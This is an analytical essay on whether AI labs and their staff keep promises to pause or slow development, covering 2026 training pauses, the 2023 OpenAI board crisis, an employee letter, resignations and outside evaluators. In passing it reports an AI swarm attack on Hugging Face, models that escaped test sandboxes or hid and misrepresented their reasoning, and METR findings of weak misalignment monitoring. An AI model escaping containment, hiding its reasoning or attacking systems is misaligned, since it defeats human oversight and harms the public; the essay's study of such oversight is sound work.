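In most of the psychology experiments, people expected to be braver or more principled than they were. The labs sometimes erred in the other direction. OpenAI said in June that companies acting alone should not decide such matters, but it later paused on its own. Also in June, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single lab would mostly change who was in the lead, but in November it delayed its next model without asking anyone to match it.

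Amodei's change of mind is the best documented. He writes that the idea of pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. By September 2026 he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The attack on Hugging Face had helped change his mind. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anyone who predicted his behaviour in 2026 from his 2023 view would have expected him to be less cautious than he was.

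However, his position changed less than the headlines suggest. He now wants to slow down, which he used to dismiss along with pausing, but he has never accepted a full pause and still rejected one in November. His remark about 2023 is a recollection, and at the time Anthropic was promising in writing to pause if its safeguards fell behind. He could consistently think that a general slowdown was pointless then but might make sense later.

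That distinction may explain why the June statements were such poor predictors. The companies were arguing about large pauses that would bind the industry or make one lab lose its lead. In July they had to decide whether to stop some training for two weeks while engineers repaired the sandboxes. Few people had asked them about a short pause like that. A forecaster would have learned more by asking how long a company was prepared to stop, and for what reason, than by asking whether it believed in pausing.

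Amodei has more or less said how long a delay could last. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's, and in November that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Unless China slows down too, his argument allows a delay of months, but hardly the extra year or two that he thinks would help so much.

### Why they slowed down

Altman wrote on X that OpenAI's August measures kept a commitment, since "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety. Fortune (2026) supports him. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, so that it could work out further safeguards. Astra may have reached that level, and OpenAI slowed down.

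OpenAI's delay of Astra is the best evidence from 2026 that an if-then commitment can work when its condition is met. Karnofsky had argued that a rule requiring a painful pause puts pressure on assessors to find that a model falls below the threshold. OpenAI's assessors said they could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, and the company treated that as enough to delay the release. But the rule had not yet become very painful, since the delay lasted less than four weeks and Karnofsky was worried about pauses that might last years.

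The dates also only partly fit this explanation. If Kahn is right that the two-week pause began in late July, the finding of 7 August can't have triggered it, although earlier warning signs might have. On the day OpenAI described the pause, it also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI did follow the rule before changing it, whereas Anthropic had removed its pause rule before any model triggered it.

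The July pause looks more like a reaction to the attack. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Altman told *Time* that the decision wasn't about a single incident, and that getting safety right matters more than "any company's momentum". But in its statement, OpenAI listed the attack first among the developments that had "added urgency" to its work, and said that it paused some runs immediately afterwards. Given that statement and Altman's remark about feeling the breach viscerally, fear was probably part of the reason.

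Loewenstein's theory would then predict that the caution fades, as demand for earthquake insurance does after a quake. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's second pause was slightly shorter than its first, but the second incident was much less serious, so the comparison is weak evidence. Anthropic is a better test because its longest announced delay began more than three months after the July incidents. If alarm had been the only motive, the delays should have become shorter by then. Either the alarm lasted, or the company had made caution a policy while the alarm was still fresh.

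The companies also had commercial and political reasons to look careful. In early September both were reportedly preparing for stock market listings at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and Nolan observes that they seemed to be competing to appear more attuned to safety. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. The midterm elections were less than two months away when Amodei published his September essay, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that without a pause, more of OpenAI's researchers would have left.

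The wish to please investors is a weaker explanation for these delays than it may seem. In an interview released on 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its listing and revealed its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. If Anthropic had wanted the announcement to attract buyers, making it before the sale would have been more useful. But the company may also have waited because the news could put buyers off, so the timing doesn't settle its motive.

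Political pressure is harder to dismiss, and responding to it isn't necessarily discreditable. If companies slow down because they fear legislation, forecasters should watch legislators. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and notes growing calls for restrictions, so this pressure will probably outlast the memory of the July attack.

### Do a few weeks count?

Some critics think these delays are too small or too haphazard to matter much. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. He said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Mowshowitz considers even the best of Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". The education writer Stephen Downes described OpenAI's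 November proposal for limits on superintelligence as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

The companies have defenders too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not that they delay for any fixed period. Roger Dearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

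He is right about the race. If a lab is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up half its lead, which is a sacrifice. But six weeks is less than an eighth of the shorter period that he said would greatly reduce the risk. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will give up some competitive advantage to be cautious than that it has been cautious enough.

OpenAI's two general training pauses add up to 25 days, or about a third of the time between the discovery of the July attack and the restart on 1 October, which is more than most people would have predicted in June. The pauses did not cover the same work, though, and both times the company had good practical reasons to stop, because it could hardly keep testing models in sandboxes that didn't hold them. It could start again once the sandboxes were fixed, whereas a leader who had lost faith in the safety of AI itself would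 have no such repair to wait for.

After the summer pauses, the OpenAI researcher known online as Roon hoped that next time companies would slow down "proactively", before losing control of anything. Anthropic's winter delay, due to end in January 2027, is the first case on this list that fits that description. If the security work is unfinished by then and a rival has just released a stronger model, Anthropic will have to decide whether to postpone the training again, as Amodei has said it would.

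## Researchers and employees: refusing, resigning and speaking out

When Anthropic's training delay ends in January 2027, Amodei can decide to start the run or postpone it again, but he needs engineers to carry it out. If enough of them refuse, the company cannot build the model. What employees say they would do is therefore evidence about what a lab will do, and it is partly independent of what its leaders say.

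Staff can also make it harder for a leader to stop. Researchers who think a pause is a mistake can move to a rival that hasn't paused, and a leader who expects this has one more reason to keep going. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed. This is the clearest demonstration of employees' power so far, but it did not make the lab more careful.

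### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Altman, the chief executive, had said in an interview that June that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important. On 16 November four of the six directors signed a document removing him. They were Ilya Sutskever (also the company's chief scientist), Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and announced the next day that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner later testified to a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause.

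Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence against Altman, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*, and had set it out for the directors in a 52-page memo. Field writes in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that much of the material came from Murati.

Greg Brockman and senior researcher Jakub Pachocki resigned on the day of the announcement. Over the weekend the board replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have "imploded" without Altman's 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026). Field puts the number of signatures at more than 750. By either count, at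 least nine in ten employees signed, and Murati's name came first.

By Monday 20 November Sutskever had signed it too. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) recounts that he publicly regretted his "participation in the board's actions" and voted to reinstate Altman. That same Monday, Meyer's *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (2023) reported that Altman and Brockman now worked for Microsoft. On Wednesday Altman was back in charge of OpenAI, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

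### What moved them

Most of the evidence about motives comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Witnesses were describing events two or more years old, and several had money or reputation at stake.

Sutskever told the court that he reversed himself because he believed "the company would be destroyed" otherwise (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He also said he had put his life into OpenAI and felt "a great deal of ownership" of it, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He didn't say that he had been wrong about Altman. He seems to have kept his opinion of Altman but abandoned the ouster because it turned out to threaten OpenAI, which he cared about more.

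Sutskever said in his deposition that he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He had spent a year thinking about whether Altman should go, but apparently little of it on what would happen the day after. Like the people in Diekmann's studies, he seems to have focused on the offence and overlooked his other motives. He also stayed off the internet that weekend and at first didn't know about the staff revolt, so he may have learned the consequences of his vote all at once.

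One exchange from that week bears on the promise "we would stop". The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, roughly, that it would be consistent. Asked about this under oath, Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would agree, but that at the time his answer was definitely no. A leader who promises to stop is promising to act in such circumstances. But that leader could accept in principle that safety might require sacrificing the company, and still never judge a real situation extreme enough to do it.

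Money may also have mattered. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, but he had said in the deposition that he was not concerned during the crisis about losing his equity. A stake that large gave him a strong reason to save the company, but it does not show that he acted for that reason. He also faulted the board for rushing, being inexperienced and taking poor legal advice, so some of his regret was about how the directors had carried out their decision.

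Murati's case looks like a sharper reversal but may not be one. She had criticised Altman in writing in 2022 and stood by this at the trial, where she accused him of sowing distrust among executives. But she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had feared the company "completely blowing up", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). If that is right, the directors mistook a complaint about a boss for a willingness to replace him. Toner's account is less kind. She testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind", and that she would not serve as interim chief unless the board could make its decision look legitimate.

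There is much less testimony from the hundreds of others who signed. Many were plainly loyal to Altman, and posted hearts online to show it. The directors had given employees only a vague explanation, and the signers wrote to the board that its process had "jeopardized all of this work". Many also owned equity, and the crisis had put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. Each of these was a reason to sign, so nobody can now tell how much each one mattered.

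Employees also risked little by making the threat, because Microsoft had offered them jobs under the same boss. Once most of them had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out. More than nine in ten said they would leave, but the board gave in, so nobody found out how many really would have.

The crisis still shows that a board can be unable to use a power it formally has. Suppose Anthropic's trust and directors ordered a halt based on evidence they couldn't publish. Employees who trusted Amodei more than the trustees might react much as OpenAI's employees did, particularly if a rival offered them jobs. They would probably resist less if Amodei announced the halt himself.

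### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several frontier labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies close to automating AI research were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

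The website soon listed 1,171 signatories, and the total passed 1,200 within a day or so. Many were senior, including Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist (by now Pachocki) and chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Meta's chief AI scientist. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in a copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories on the first day, so nearly a quarter withheld their names.

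The letter was mild. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point, and did not promise to do anything themselves. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had talked to many signatories, said they "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so employees there who signed it were agreeing with their employers. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling".

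Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends the soft wording because it let people sign who disagreed about whether and when to intervene. The drawback for a forecaster is that the list of signatories doesn't show these differences. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment saying that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Their colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, and another OpenAI signatory wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". These people would presumably behave quite differently if someone told them to halt a training run.

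Mowshowitz also quotes a count by Andrew Trask of how many employees signed at each company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The LinkedIn totals are rough. According to other figures, OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, which would raise its share to nearly 8%. The totals also include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, who aren't needed to train a model.

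At least 90% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to resign in 2023, and fewer than 10% signed one asking the government for help in 2026. In 2023 the dispute was about their own workplace, executives were collecting the signatures, and everyone knew about it by Sunday night. Many of the people who didn't sign in 2026 may never have considered it. We therefore can't conclude from the difference that they cared less about the danger than about Altman. But the comparison suggests that employees act together most readily when their own company seems to be at stake, and a pause can look like a threat to the company too.

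### Leaving, and agreeing but staying

Some employees have gone further and resigned. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. Jan Leike left a few weeks later, after his team had trouble getting computing power. *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns* reports two resignations in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left to study poetry and wrote that the world was in peril, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with a public warning.

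Jacob Coxon's resignation drew the most attention. He had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for a total of three years, Huamani (2026) reported, and had signed the July letter, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that had more than 115 million views by the next day. He also called on other staff to rethink their work (*Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

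Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. He told Axios that he had been there for four months and that employees' shares vest after six. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, and four months is not long enough to become very attached to a place. Someone who had spent five years building a team there would find it harder to leave.

Coxon left Anthropic for an unusual reason. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he predicted that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

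Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this and stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Pachocki wrote in the same week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also stayed at his company, OpenAI, although he had resigned from it on the spot in 2023.

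Both men may well be right to stay. An alignment researcher who thinks the danger is great has a good reason to keep working on alignment, and Pachocki can influence what OpenAI trains. But their choices show that a person's estimate of the danger is a poor predictor of whether they will leave. Hubinger and Coxon both thought extinction was a serious possibility, and they differed mostly in their view of Anthropic. An interviewer who wants to predict what a researcher will do should ask what the company would have to do to make her refuse or resign, and whether it has already come close.

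None of these departures stopped a training run. A large lab can replace one researcher, and a resignation removes a possible objector. It may still have some effect by making the lab's leaders fear that others will follow. Andrew Freedman thinks more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, staff helped bring about the 2026 pauses mostly through the risk that they would leave.

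### Alarm over unreleased models

By November 2026, the worry had spread well beyond the few employees who had resigned publicly. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the labs could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources described models that were hard or impossible to contain in tests and that sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

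Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared those executives would choose profit over safety. This forecast deserves some weight because the employees have seen how the same executives settled smaller conflicts between safety and a launch date. However, people who talk to a reporter about these fears are likely to be the most worried, and some of the sources may have worked outside the companies.

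OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned the delayed pretraining that Amodei described in more detail six days later. The spokesperson added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This complicates the staff's complaint, because a lab could satisfy everyone who objects to a release by keeping the model internal, and then use it to build the next one.

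If labs keep their best models to themselves, outsiders will have less chance of noticing a problem and will depend more on employees who are prepared to report one. The Amsterdam experiment suggests that far fewer people report wrongdoing than expect to. The alarmed employees in the November reports told a reporter about their fears, mostly anonymously, but the reports don't show how many of them would refuse to work on a model they thought was dangerous.

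### A pledge to walk out together

One obstacle to refusing is that a single refusal achieves little. A proposal posted in May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, tries to solve this with a conditional pledge. Each signatory would agree to stop work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab also signed. They could take unpaid leave, strike, or work only on safety.

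It would work as follows:

1. A survey asks lab employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and what stops them if not.
2. If enough are interested, a secure website collects pledges under real names and checks where each person works.
3. The site publishes running totals for each lab, without naming the lab or the people.
4. If every lab reaches *N*, the site publishes the names and the walkout begins.

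The design suits someone who would stop if others did but won't go first. It would also give forecasters a count they badly lack, of the people at each company who are prepared to make a promise that demands sacrifice. But the survey is still only a proposal, and its author could not organise it and was looking for someone else who might.

The author acknowledges several difficulties. Participants could lose their jobs, and not all of them have the savings to go months without pay. Researchers on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The site would have to confirm that a person works at a lab without alerting the lab, and the author knows of no risk-free way to do this. The survey would probably need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a partner university or research institute. Researchers in China may face government scrutiny as well as dismissal,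 and people anywhere may not take part if they doubt a walkout would change anything.

The requirement that every lab take part is the hardest to meet. The proposal lists seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each independently had a 70% chance of reaching *N*, the chance of all seven doing so would be about 8%. Dropping the two Chinese labs would raise that to 17%, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign. The 70% figure is invented. Success at one lab would probably encourage the others, but hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed even the July letter.

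Even if the pledge's condition were met, signers would still have to walk out. They would have signed earlier, in private, based on a number on a website. In Palermo, seeing others refuse swayed students far more than hearing about a refusal. People might be more likely to keep a pledge that brought colleagues from the same team together than one that kept everyone anonymous until the last moment, though managers could also discover the team pledge more easily.

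The author concedes that the leverage of a walkout may not last, since labs need researchers less as AI does more of the research. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. A strike by the people who supervise that work would still hurt the company. But if the decisive moment comes when a system can improve itself, the company may be able to carry on for some time without the staff who object.

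### Who is still there

Predicting a lab's behaviour from its employees' past statements also requires checking whether those employees still work there. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and has about 4,500 now. Even if nobody had left, the people who lived through the crisis would be only about 17% of today's staff, so the 2023 letter is evidence about a workforce that is mostly different from the current one.

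Whenever the researchers most willing to object are also the quickest to quit, departures reduce their share of the remaining staff. In a made-up example, a lab has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom would refuse to train a model they thought dangerous. Each year, 30% of the refusers leave because they dislike what they see, and 10% of the others leave for ordinary reasons. After two years, 49 refusers and 729 others remain, so the refusers' share has fallen from 10% to about 6%, not counting new hires.

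A lab's staff can become less likely to refuse without anyone changing their mind. People differ in how much risk they will accept, and after every alarming incident some of those who accept the least leave. Those still there at the decisive moment will be the people who stayed through every earlier incident. A survey of employees today would therefore overestimate how many will refuse later, even if every answer were accurate.

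The effect may be weaker than this suggests. Hubinger stayed because he thinks he can do more good inside, and people like him may be saving their objections for a moment when they would matter more. New recruits are not all indifferent to risk, since some join to work on safety. A sudden shock could also lead many employees to object in the same week, as Altman's dismissal did.

Cautious employees who leave often join another lab. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 and signed the July 2026 letter as an employee there. Moves like his may partly explain why Anthropic had the highest share of signatories, though its chief executive's signature probably helped too. If cautious employees gather at one company, its staff become more likely to insist on stopping, and staff at rival companies become less likely to. If OpenAI, where Leike once worked on controlling superintelligence,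 builds it first, he will have no say in what the company does.

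## What makes a statement harder to abandon

The statements most useful to a forecaster are those that would hold even if staff left an AI company or its leaders changed their minds. A commitment can reveal what the speaker wants today, and it can also change what the speaker will find it best to do later by making a change of course expensive or slow. A mortgage contract, for example, binds the borrower even if he signed it with no intention of paying. An honest remark in an interview may reveal a great deal without binding anyone.

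### Tied to the mast

Thomas Schelling explained how commitments become binding in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim is desperate to promise silence and may mean it, but has no way to make the kidnapper believe him. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something disgraceful, so that the kidnapper can ruin him if he talks and may therefore feel safe letting him go. A lab leader who asks rivals or legislators to rely on "we would stop" has a similar difficulty, because they may not believe it even if the leader means it.

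Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, applied the idea to people who distrust their future selves. His *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) starts from Homer's hero, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would make him steer towards them. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begged for release. By Elster's definition, people bind themselves only if their decision sets off a process in the outside world, so resolving harder doesn't count. Some of Anthropic's staff compared its scaling policy to those ropes, but the company could still release itself because its board could change the policy.

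Elster later became more sceptical about applying this to politics, arguing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions are often binding others. Lab leaders who call for laws may be doing some of this too. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make every frontier lab admit outside evaluators. Amodei wants legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Such laws would bind both companies and their rivals.

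Outsiders may learn a lot about a leader from what she spends to show she is serious about a commitment, but that spending doesn't by itself bind her to it. Suppose she has already spent *s*, and that by breaking the commitment at the decisive moment she would gain *g* but lose *c* through fines, staff departures and damage to her reputation. She ends up with −*s* if she keeps the commitment and *g* − *c* − *s* if she breaks it, so she does better by keeping it only if *c* is greater than *g*. She can't recover *s* either way, so it gives her no reason to keep her word unless she wants to justify having spent it.

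### Costly signals

A costly signal is a statement or act that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds. Here they are with examples from the labs:

| Kind | When the company pays | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tied hands | Only if it backs down | Amodei's public promise to let in evaluators |
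| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | The stock Anthropic gave to a public benefit fund |
| Instalment costs | Bit by bit, for as long as it continues | OpenAI's monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of the models it covers |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some of them back | Research on how models work inside, which may also improve products |

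CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. This fits tied hands, where a company makes a commitment that would be damaging to break, but not sunk costs, which the company has incurred whether it backs down or not. Sunk costs can therefore show what a company wants without committing it to anything. Instalment costs, which a company keeps paying over time, are more useful to a forecaster because outsiders can check whether the payments have stopped.

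It can be hard to tell whether a lab's actions show a commitment to safety. OpenAI has brought in researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, to help monitor and debug its training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, OpenAI may get back much of what it spends, and a company with no interest in safety might have hired the same researchers.

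Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin, argued in October 2026 over what Anthropic's conduct shows. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei listed things the company had done for safety at a commercial cost, such as aggressively filtering biology questions, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, clashing with the Pentagon and giving away 5% of its stock. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and dropping the pause rule. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy had needed more flexibility.

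Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were expensive, but suspects that Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons. A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if a company that cared only about profit would have refused to make it. Such a company might well have filtered biology questions, since a customer who built a weapon with its model could destroy the business. It would have had less reason to give away 5% of its stock. But the gift doesn't interrupt research, so it is much better evidence of generosity than of a willingness to stop that research.

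### Do public promises bind leaders?

A public promise constrains a leader only if somebody will punish her for breaking it. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic governments can make threats believable in this way. A president who threatens force in public and then backs down looks worse to voters than one who never made the threat, a loss Fearon called an audience cost. In his model, this cost grows as a crisis escalates, and the leader who would lose more at home is less likely to back down.

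Michael Tomz (2007) found some support for this when he described invented crises to Americans. They disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then did nothing than of one who stayed out from the start.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) examined real crises and concluded that leaders lose little by making an empty threat. They found that leaders avoid unambiguous threats because they want to keep their options open, and that the public cares more about what a government does than about whether it matches what the government said. The two findings are compatible, since leaders who expect an empty threat to hurt them have good reason to stay vague. Leaders can also reduce the damage by explaining themselves. In an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), a president who backed down lost less support if he said that new information had changed his mind.

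The labs' record looks more like the crises Snyder and Borghard studied than like Tomz's survey results. Anthropic replaced a firm promise to pause with a vague one and explained the change at length. Days later its app was near the top of the App Store, because the public was focused on its refusal to meet the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI lost customers when it signed its own Pentagon contract, but they may have left because they disliked surveillance, regardless of what Altman had said about it.

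Employees pay closer attention to these commitments than customers do, and can do more damage by leaving. But they can't be relied on to hold leaders to a promise to stop. OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023 because the board had removed their chief executive, and nobody knows whether they would have made the same threat over a broken safety rule.

### Plans that name the moment

People are also more likely to do something if they decide in advance when and how. Psychologists call a plan of the form "when X happens, I will do Y" an implementation intention. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests and found that such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of those without one. The usual explanation is that a plan makes the moment easier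 to notice and the response more automatic, so the person doesn't have to decide again.

Effects in daily life can be smaller. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) worked with a company that offered its employees free flu shots. Some employees received a letter with a space to write down the date and time they would go. About 37% of them got the shot, compared with 33% of those whose letter only gave the clinic details.

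The 0.65 is a poor guide to if-then commitments at AI companies, even though they have the same form. People in these studies mostly wanted to reach the goal already, and the plan helped them to remember, get started or resist a distraction. At the clinic, nobody disputed that flu season had begun. At a lab, many people have to agree that X has happened, some of them stand to lose by it, and those in charge can rewrite the plan before X happens. A company also has no habits of its own through which a plan could work. The nearest equivalent is probably software that halts a training run without needing anyone's approval.

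Plans may still help a lab avoid the failure that Wilson and Feynman described at Los Alamos, where it never occurred to them to reconsider when Germany fell. A plan such as "On the day Germany surrenders, we will meet to decide whether to go on" would not have forced anyone to leave, but somebody would have had to raise the question. A lab could plan a similar meeting for the day a model first passes a given test.

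### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators make it more likely that outsiders will find out if a company breaks its word, which raises whatever audience cost there is, but they do not bind the company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He wants them to check a lab's training methods as well as its finished models, and to report incidents.

Several labs have given outsiders some access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that began in February 2026, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require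 them to remove some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's version is narrower. Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. The promise shrank in about nine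 weeks, without an emergency.

Outsiders had already said what they would consider credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators who control what they write and whose pay never depends on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalating problems. A four-month pilot could grow into an arrangement like this, but for now OpenAI can let it end.

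### What METR could not confirm

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times and has not simply accepted them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a February report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low.

The August report covered the risk that the models themselves were misaligned. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that this risk was low, which they attributed mostly to the models' limited capabilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They could not confirm that the models were aligned, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher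 risk if there was one. They concluded from examples missing from the public version that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If low capability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, that reason weakens with every new model, and Anthropic might not notice when it should stop.

The October review was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic removed nothing, though it had the right to block the review. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on far more private material. The study says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still tell readers about the redactions and which kinds of evidence were missing.

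The same work revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. This small difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets one of its thresholds at a doubling of the rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk was low, but says that models from mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

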